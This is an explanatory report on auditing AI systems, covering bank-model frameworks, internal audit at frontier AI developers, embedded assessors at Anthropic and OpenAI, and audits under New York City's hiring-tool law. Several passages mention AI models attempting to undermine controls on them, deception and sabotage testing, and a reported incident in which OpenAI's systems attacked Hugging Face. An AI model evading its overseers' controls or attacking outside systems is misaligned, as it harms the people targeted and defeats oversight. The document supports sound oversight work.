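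| NIST framework | MEASURE 2.11 | Approval rates by group, reasons for the choice of metric | A list of the outcomes that the bank adopted |
| GAO framework | Data practices and performance practices | Data records, approval rates by group | Answers to GAO's questions on both kinds of bias |
| IIA framework | An audit of how the first two lines control the risk | The comparison reports that the auditor inspects | Working papers that let someone else repeat the audit |
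| Federal Reserve guidance | Indirectly, if bias makes predictions wrong or exposes the bank to losses | Purpose, data, version, monitoring results | Evidence of effective challenge by people with enough standing |
| OCC framework | Data and compliance, mainly where generative AI or an agent takes part in the decision | Data records, test results, incident reports | The agent's permissions and the points where a person must approve |

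The frameworks overlap most in the facts about the model: its version, purpose, data and test results. They differ mainly in who must examine those facts and what question that person is asking. For version 3.7, a validator working only from the April guidance could report that the predictions are accurate. An ISO auditor would report that the bank skipped a test its own procedure requires. An auditor using GAO's practices would then look for the source of the gap in the data. These conclusions are compatible, but a board that received only the validator's would have a poor picture of the model.

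### What one evidence file can do

The bank can reasonably keep one file on the model for all six purposes. Every record in it should carry the model's version and fingerprint, a date, an owner and a list of the requirements it supports. A single comparison of approval rates for version 3.7 could then serve as evidence of an ISO control, of NIST's MEASURE 2.11 and of GAO's practice on biased results. The data records would support even more requirements. Sharing one file would also keep three teams from calculating the same gap in approval rates in different ways and disagreeing about which figure is correct.

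Such a file cannot meet requirements that apply to the whole organisation, such as the ISO management review, which covers every AI system within the certificate's scope. The lending team cannot write the auditor's part either. The file may contain the final audit report, but the auditor should keep the working papers where the people being audited cannot edit them.

The file cannot settle the legal question either. A lawyer would want to know about a gap of 5.3 points, but the gap is not a finding of discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lawyers may also restrict access to analysis they commissioned for legal advice, in which case the shared file can record only that the analysis exists and who holds it.

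Some of the evidence may not exist for other products. US lenders collect applicants' sex, race and ethnicity for most home loans but generally may not ask credit card applicants for them. For the card model, the bank would have to estimate group membership from data such as names and addresses. The file should label those results as estimates and give their likely error, because a reader could otherwise assume that a three-point gap was measured as reliably as the gap for home loans.

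Reusing a record also spreads its mistakes. If somebody had filed the comparison for version 3.6 under version 3.7, the ISO audit, the NIST self-assessment and the report to the board would all contain the same wrong figure, and their agreement would look like confirmation. At least one reviewer should rerun the comparison on the deployed model before relying on a shared record.

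## Independence, access and timing of audits inside AI companies

A standing internal audit function is a permanent department that reports to the board and checks how the company manages its risks. With one in place, a company has mostly settled in advance who will run each audit, what they may see and who will read the result. A company that sets up each audit from scratch has to make these decisions every time, often with a launch date approaching. Banks have long had internal audit departments, but developers of the most capable AI models have relied more on tests by outside organisations. Some of these organisations began working inside the AI companies in late 2026.

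### How a standing function works

The board approves a short charter that defines what the auditors may examine, gives them the right to see records and question staff, and names the people they report to. Without one, an engineer who doesn't want to hand over a log can reasonably ask who authorised the request.

The chief audit executive runs the internal audit function and, under the IIA's standards, answers to the board. The board approves the audit plan and budget and takes part in decisions to appoint or dismiss the executive. The standards also presume that auditors lack objectivity about work they were responsible for in the past 12 months, so an engineer who moves from the safety team to internal audit cannot immediately audit that team.

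The chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan, typically for the next 12 months. According to Gomez and colleagues, the IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing it every quarter. Auditors usually examine high-risk areas every year but may examine low-risk ones only every two or three years.

After each audit, managers agree on corrections and dates, and the auditors later check the results. If managers accept a risk that the chief audit executive considers too high, the executive must raise it with the board. This partly fills the gap in SMACTR, under which a manager could accept every finding and launch the product anyway. The executive cannot veto the decision, but directors would hear about it from someone other than that manager.

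### Schuett's case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) writes that frontier AI models are hard to govern because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a released model is hard to stop from causing harm, and models can spread quickly. Developers also did not seem to follow other industries' best practices in risk governance. Schuett argues that internal audit could identify practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact.

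The argument about directors is probably the most important, because they otherwise learn about safety mainly from the executives they supervise. The argument depends on the board being able to act on what it learns. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A chief audit executive might have given that board better evidence, but would not have increased its power.

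Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. Such auditors are hard to find because few people have experience of both auditing and advanced AI.

### What each choice of scope and staff costs

Gomez and colleagues distinguish model, system and governance audits, which impose different burdens. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Many developers already arrange outside tests before release, which reduces the extra burden.

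System audits are cheaper because auditors can borrow methods from ordinary IT and security audits. These audits can show whether the company would notice an attacker getting past the model's safeguards, but not how often attackers succeed. Governance audits cost least because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can miss broken controls at a company that keeps orderly meeting minutes. Gomez and colleagues rate these costs as high, medium and low based on argument rather than measurement, so a company's own costs are likely to differ.

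The company also has to decide who does the work.

| Staffing | Main advantages | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the systems, and sensitive data stay inside | Outsiders may distrust the results, and the team takes time to build |
| Shared between employees and outside specialists | The company can bring in rare skills for a particular audit | Someone has to coordinate the work and decide who owns each finding |
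| Outsourced | The function starts quickly, with established methods | Sensitive data leave the company, and the provider may also want to sell it other services |

A company can change how much of its internal audit function it outsources as it grows. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a shared one and then to a largely in-house one. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The executive can then limit what those specialists see. When the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions. This kept the underlying evidence confidential, but METR had to trust much of what the company told it.

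### How often to audit

Annual audits are normal in other industries, but at AI companies they suit governance better than models, which change faster. Gomez and colleagues cite figures from 2024 and 2025 showing major model releases about 110 days apart and training computation doubling about every six months. At that pace, a company would release about three more models before the next annual audit, and the newest would have used roughly four times as much computation as the one the auditors examined.

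Quarterly audits would keep the evidence more current, but the same engineers and safety staff would have to give interviews and find documents four times a year. Gomez and colleagues would audit quarterly only in the riskiest areas or in the period after a serious incident. For a sudden problem, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, which gives only limited assurance and could still take half the time between two releases.

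Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. A program could compare the list of people who can copy a model's weights with the list of people approved to do so, and report any mismatch the same day. Once it works, it creates little work for staff, but it is expensive to build and handles a lot of sensitive data. It also needs its own audit, because a program that stopped reading one of the two lists might report no mismatches for months.

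### From a cyber-misuse risk to an audit plan

Gomez and colleagues describe five stages of planning: understand the organisation, assess its risks, list everything that could be audited, write the plan, and carry out and report the audits. The following example applies them to the risk that criminals use a company's model to break into hospital networks. The details and numbers are invented.

The auditors first find out who can use the model, which safeguards the company relies on and what it has promised publicly. They then rate the risk, which managers call "severe" without safeguards and "moderate" with them. The auditors should plan from the "severe" rating, because the "moderate" one depends on the safeguards working, which nobody has checked independently.

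Next, the auditors list every part of the company they could audit (the audit universe) and pick out the parts that affect this risk. Five of those parts go into the plan.

| What to audit | Question | Audits a year | Auditor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Do the tests show what a skilled attacker could achieve with the model? | 3, before major releases | 3 × 25 = 75 |
| Filter for attack requests | Does it block requests that attackers have reworded? | 2 | 2 × 20 = 40 |
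| Usage monitoring | Do serious alerts lead to a ban in time? | 1 | 40 |
| Incident response | Can staff cut off an attacker at night? | 1 | 25 |
| Release decisions | Did anyone override a safety objection, and why? | 1 | 20 |

The total is 200 days. The board approves 230, which leaves 30 for a rapid review if something unexpected happens.

In their review of usage monitoring, the auditors sample 60 serious alerts and find that nine waited more than three days for review, although the company's rule allows one day. All nine arrived on weekends, when nobody was on duty. The security manager agrees to set up a weekend rota by 1 March, and the auditors plan to check another sample in May. The auditors should also report to the board whether anyone misused the model during those delays, since a late review is a much smaller problem if the account turned out to be harmless.

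The threat may change before May, as it did in 2025 when attackers went from directing Anthropic's model closely to letting it carry out most of an attack. The chief audit executive might then want to audit usage monitoring every quarter. This would take 160 days instead of 40 and bring the total to 320, 90 more than the board approved. The board can pay for more auditors, accept fewer audits elsewhere or fund software to do part of the checking. In each case, the directors know what they are giving up, which they would not if the auditors shortened every audit to fit the budget without telling them.

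### Independence, and a trial in Gujarat

An outside firm hired by the company shares the internal auditor's conflict of interest, because the company pays it too. A large randomised trial has tested how much this payment arrangement matters, though for pollution audits rather than AI audits.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. Plants normally choose and pay these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different system. For those plants, the researchers chose each auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings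 were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59 percent did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Pollution from plants under the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from replacing dishonest auditors.

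The trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits. It suggests that Gomez and colleagues are optimistic in rating the independence risk of outsourcing as low. The trial is weaker evidence about any single remedy because it changed several things at once. For example, random selection might have had little effect without the repeated measurements.

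The comparison with AI companies also has limits. A second engineer can remeasure the concentration of dust in a chimney, and the law sets the maximum. Many AI audits require judgement about what to test and how much risk is acceptable, so a lenient auditor can choose easy questions without reporting a false number. Gujarat also had enough auditing firms to choose between them at random, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and several have worked with the same companies for years. Finally, the trial did not study employees who report to a board. They might be more honest than hired firms because they don't compete for the next contract, or less honest because their careers depend on the company.

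A company can still copy parts of the Gujarat system. The board can set the chief audit executive's pay without tying it to sales or launch dates, and hire someone else to repeat a random sample of audits. The IIA already requires an outside assessment of the whole internal audit function at least every five years, but repeating a few audits every year would be much closer to what the Gujarat engineers did.

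An assessor can also work unpaid. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models. It therefore has no fee to lose, but a company it criticises could still refuse it access next time.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's work. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The staff survey it relied on was small and had poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Internal auditors' drafts are rarely made public, but METR published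 both its original review and one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the company had got wrong the first time.

### What auditors need to see

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors will miss too much if they can only send a model questions and read the answers. It distinguishes this "black-box" access from "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

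With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model. If a model refuses to write attack software in 300 tests, it may lack the ability or it may only have learned to refuse. If the copy writes the software well after a short retraining, the model probably already had the ability.

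How much a result from retraining the model matters depends on the threat. Customers who can reach a model only through a website cannot retrain it, so a developer could argue that the result matters little for them. That argument fails if somebody steals the weights or if the company sells retraining as a service. Outside-the-box access is harder to argue against, because auditors cannot learn by questioning the model whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts.

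Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Each extra person or computer with access gives thieves another way in. Assessors are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a part of its systems it had accidentally exposed. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR, 2026).

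Tiered access is one way to limit the danger. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four types, from less to more sensitive, and auditors get only what an audit requires. For the hospital example, the types would look like this:

- structural information, such as the organisation chart and the board's minutes, shows who is responsible for cyber risk
- procedural information, such as the manual for handling alerts, shows whether the rules make sense
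- operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow the rules
- technical information, such as logs, test results and the model itself, shows whether the safeguards work.

An auditor can find late weekend alerts without access to the model's weights, but if the company withholds its incident records, the auditor can only review the manual.

For the most sensitive material, a company can set up a clean room, an isolated environment where auditors can examine the material and run tests but cannot take copies away. It can also limit the time auditors have and the amount they can examine. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examined the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Under such limits, an auditor may have to stop just after finding something odd. The company and the auditor should therefore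 agree in advance on how the auditor can get an extension, and the auditor should report any refusal.

### What the law and the Code require

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring internal audit. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company's processes for managing such risks are adequate. The Code's examples are a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code leaves the structure and staffing to the company.

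The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators to test these models. A company can skip this testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception is understandable because so few evaluators are available, but it gives a company that dislikes outside testing a reason to set demanding qualifications.

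California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes their internal governance and how they use outside assessors. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and requires developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel and to update directors on the reports at least every quarter. These updates give the board some of the information Schuett wanted internal audit to provide.

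SB 53 doesn't require an audit, although an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year. SB 53 does allow penalties of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own published framework. An internal auditor can use that framework as audit criteria, and the penalty gives managers a legal reason to care about the findings, though it also gives the company a reason to promise as little as it can in the framework.

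The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Like California's law, it does not require a yearly independent audit.

In 2026, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge leaves important details, such as access and the right to publish, to agreements between each company and its assessors.

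### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testing used to happen mostly shortly before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of several abilities, including deception and hacking. But some risks arise long before release, when employees already use a model inside the company. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the cause of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded assessor, but the timing supports it, since tests of a finished model come too late to catch a problem during training.

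In September 2026, after details of the attack became public, both companies promised outside assessors access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that METR had begun such work. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, but examiners have a legal right to see what they ask for, while METR depends on Anthropic's consent. Unlike examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its results.

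Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run, in which a model learns from rewards.

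Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, has a different role. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, which may well make OpenAI's models safer but is closer to consulting than to an audit.

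The terms of three of the agreements differ in ways that affect what the public can learn.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Described as similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Assessors publish, and the company has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees say | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
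| Redaction | Anthropic may remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosure of limits | METR may say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Transluce may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

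News coverage, such as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), emphasized that Anthropic had no veto. The power to redact can matter just as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

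A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Readers know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR on how well the evidence supports the conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second assessor with the same access might reasonably have reached a different conclusion. Letting a second organisation read the full version would allow a check like the one in Gujarat without publishing any secrets.

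OpenAI's restrictions begin earlier, by limiting what assessors can find out. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because an engineer who knows about a skipped test may not be one of the approved employees and may not want the company to know about the conversation.

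Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistakes and rumours, and ordinary auditors also look for a second source. But OpenAI, the company under assessment, can decline to confirm a claim. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers could learn something from a long list of refusals.

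OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Altman had promised that level of access in September.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had already included time to fix problems among its principles for outside assessments. A delay makes sense if the finding would help an attacker exploit a flaw. It is harder to justify if the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because publication would not make that more dangerous.

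Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes about access directly to the committee, an arrangement that resembles good internal audit practice. Directors will therefore learn about problems in unreleased models even if Transluce cannot publish them. But the committee will get only one report, on a narrow subject. Transluce negotiated its scope with OpenAI, and its staff will leave after six weeks. A chief audit executive could choose the next subject from a risk assessment and return in May to check the weekend rota.

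### What is known about the companies' own auditors

Alphabet and Microsoft have internal audit functions overseen by their boards' audit committees, as is normal for large listed companies. This is little evidence that they audit AI safety, since internal auditors could spend the whole year on accounting, privacy and security. Neither company appears to have published an internal audit of whether it follows its own rules for its most capable models.

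Less is public about internal audit at OpenAI and Anthropic. An internal team at Anthropic reviewed the company's 2025 report on sabotage risk, separately from METR's review. This was similar to an internal audit of one document, but the reviewers were safety researchers rather than auditors reporting to the board. Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of assurance covering either developer's governance or compliance with its own safety framework. The companies' security certificates and tests of particular models covered much narrower subjects.

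Companies in all industries rarely publish internal audit reports, so the lack of published reports does not prove that AI companies aren't doing audits. A developer could resolve much of the uncertainty without revealing secrets by stating whether it has a chief audit executive and who can dismiss that person, and when its auditors last checked a model release against its safety framework.

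## How audits have worked in practice

Many organisations now audit AI systems, but there is much less public evidence that audits change those systems. Surveys show how often internal auditors say they look at AI. Three cases show more about what auditors find and what happens next: a drug company's audit against its own ethics principles, New York City's law on hiring tools, and a US inspection of a firm that used AI agents to write its manufacturing documents.

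### What internal auditors report

Loupe (2026) reports in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* that 77 percent of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. The figure is only a rough indication because Loupe's summary does not identify the sample or the sponsor. The summary also does not specify what an assessment involves, so the term could cover both an hour's conversation about the company's chatbot policy and a test of a CV-screening tool on several thousand applications.

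Far fewer audit leaders, only 28 percent, are confident that their teams can audit AI risks effectively, according to Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*. Optro, formerly AuditBoard, sells software to auditors and benefits if they feel unprepared. Chambers, who has worked on the series since 2022, says Optro ran the survey with Panterra Research among audit leaders in North America and Europe. A department can include AI in its audit plan without being confident that it can audit AI well.

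Optro also found that 63 percent of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. This may be the more serious problem, because auditors at these organisations can still check a hiring tool against employment law but have no company limit to compare the tool's pass rates with.

Some widely quoted figures measure auditors' own use of AI rather than their audits of AI systems. Gartner (2026) announced that 93 percent of audit functions use AI and 60 percent lack a formal strategy for it. Gibson (2026), in *Audit functions use AI, but many lack a formal strategy*, traces the first figure to a webinar poll and says the survey questioned 161 chief audit executives in May 2026. A department that drafts its reports with a chatbot counts as using AI even if it has never audited an AI system.

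Optro's *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that 56 percent of internal audit teams name falling behind on AI as their top strategic risk. This figure gives little indication of how well they check other departments' models. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Survey from The IIA and AuditBoard Report Reveals Growing Awareness* (2026) reports that four in ten of more than 370 respondents felt prepared for fraud that criminals commit with AI.

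Limited funding restricts what auditors can do. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), which has Optro as a partner, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit between October and December 2025. In a year, the share reporting insufficient funding had risen from 22 to 30 percent, and the share reporting smaller budgets had risen from 11 to 19 percent. Financial reporting, cybersecurity and IT already take up much of their audit plans, so an audit of a hiring tool competes with work that the law may require. Financial firms were the exception, with 40 percent reporting larger budgets and 9 percent smaller ones.

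These surveys contain little information about what auditors test. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) states that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal auditors often find errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. *Execs distrust AI outputs after internal audit flags errors* (Hodge, 2026) reports that such findings have made executives more sceptical. This suggests that auditors find real faults and managers notice them, but it doesn't establish that anyone repaired the systems.

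### AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit

Mökander and Floridi examined AstraZeneca's internal activities for 12 months as the biopharmaceutical company prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its AI. Their account, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), is one of the few detailed descriptions of such an audit in a large company. They wrote more about how the audit fitted into the organisation than about faults in particular models.

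Earlier research had concentrated on metrics and ways of displaying results, but the main difficulties at AstraZeneca were ones that large companies also face in other kinds of governance. The first was agreeing on common standards across a decentralised organisation. One team in such a company might use machine learning to choose molecules and another to forecast sales, and each may already have its own rules for testing and approval.

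The company also had to decide what the audit covered. A narrow definition of AI could leave out a simple statistical model that affects patients, while a broad one could include thousands of harmless spreadsheets. Then it had to explain the new requirements to staff and persuade them to change how they worked.

The last difficulty, measuring actual outcomes, remained unresolved. A company can count the people it has trained and the projects it has reviewed, but those numbers don't measure whether the reviews prevented any harm. To find out, AstraZeneca would have needed to record how its systems performed before the audit and run a comparable test afterwards.

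Mökander and Floridi's companion article with three AstraZeneca employees, *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (2022), recommends building on a company's existing policies and governance structures and concentrating on risk in development and purchasing. This is practical advice, since staff are more likely to follow one extra step in a familiar procedure than a separate ethics process. But the article draws on its writers' own experience of shaping AstraZeneca's AI governance, so it is not a detached account. The case is good evidence that a large company can carry out an ethics-based audit, but it is weak evidence of what such an audit achieves.

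### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of certain hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Although these are not internal audits, they are useful evidence because employers must publish a summary of the results, which companies rarely do with their own audits.

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies only on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read only high-scoring CVs would probably be covered. Another employer could use the same software as one of several equally important factors and have no obligations under the law.

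A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The auditor compares either selection rates or the share of applicants who score above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor expresses these comparisons as impact ratios, the measure used in the four-fifths rule. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

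#### Few published audits

Five months after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported that 155 students had searched employers' websites as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

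The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs was not covered. Some could still have been looking for an auditor, and others may have sent their notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so employers of warehouse or shop workers may behave differently.

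A larger study confirms that published audits are rare. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

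#### What the audits contain

Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below that level in 53 percent of audits. The figures differ partly because the first is a count of ratios and the second is a share of audits. Each audit reports many ratios, one for each group and combination of groups, and a single low ratio is enough for the audit to be included in the 53 percent.

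Both results depend on knowing the applicants' sex and race. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race was unknown. Some audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. To see how much this could matter, they calculated a group's selection rate as if every unknown applicant belonged to it. The rate would be lowest if none of the unknown applicants had been selected and highest if all of them had.

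The table applies this to invented figures for a CV-screening tool. The tool selects 100 of 200 men (50 percent), and the sex of another 60 applicants is unknown.

| Assumption about the 60 | Women selected | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 90 of 200 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 90 of 260 | 34.6% | 0.69 |
| All women, all selected | 150 of 260 | 57.7% | 1.15 |

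The published ratio would be 0.90, but the true one could be well below 0.8. Among the real audits that disclosed enough information, 70 percent of ratios could fall below 0.8 in this way. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this if an employer has too few records, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. One auditor had a program draw applicants' scores at random. Because those scores did not come from the hiring tool, the audit would find roughly equal scores for men and women however the tool treated them. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

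Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers' reports seemed to contain results from the same analyses. An applicant reading one of these reports often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer, or whether it used a stricter cut-off score than the others.

#### What auditors say about the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

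Auditors disagreed about what an auditor may do. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit or advised them on reducing bias. One said that helping clients manage their data improved the audit. Others thought that an auditor should give no advice at all. A few employers had another of their departments carry out the audit and considered this independent. That arrangement can work for an internal audit, but the law requires an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the tool.

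The auditors also said the results were easy to manipulate. One said a dishonest auditor could pick rows from a client's data that "would give stellar results". City rules forbid guessing applicants' sex or race, but interviewees said this still happened, often based on names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

Software can speed up the calculation. Eticas, an audit firm, built software for audits under New York City's Local Law 144 after studying published ones. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report that the firm had problems with data requirements, the groups covered, the metrics and the reliability of the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules also leave auditors to decide, among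 other things, how to get access to the hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

#### The state comptroller's review

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

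The department mostly waited for complaints, which few applicants were in a position to make. Even the trained students in Wright's study often failed to find an audit or notice within half an hour. An applicant who suspected a violation could call the city's 311 hotline, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

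Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's complaint records were incomplete. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. These promises resulted from the audit, though the comptroller audited a city department rather than a hiring tool. In August 2026, the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still pointing employers to the December 2025 review.

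### Purolea's AI-written manufacturing documents

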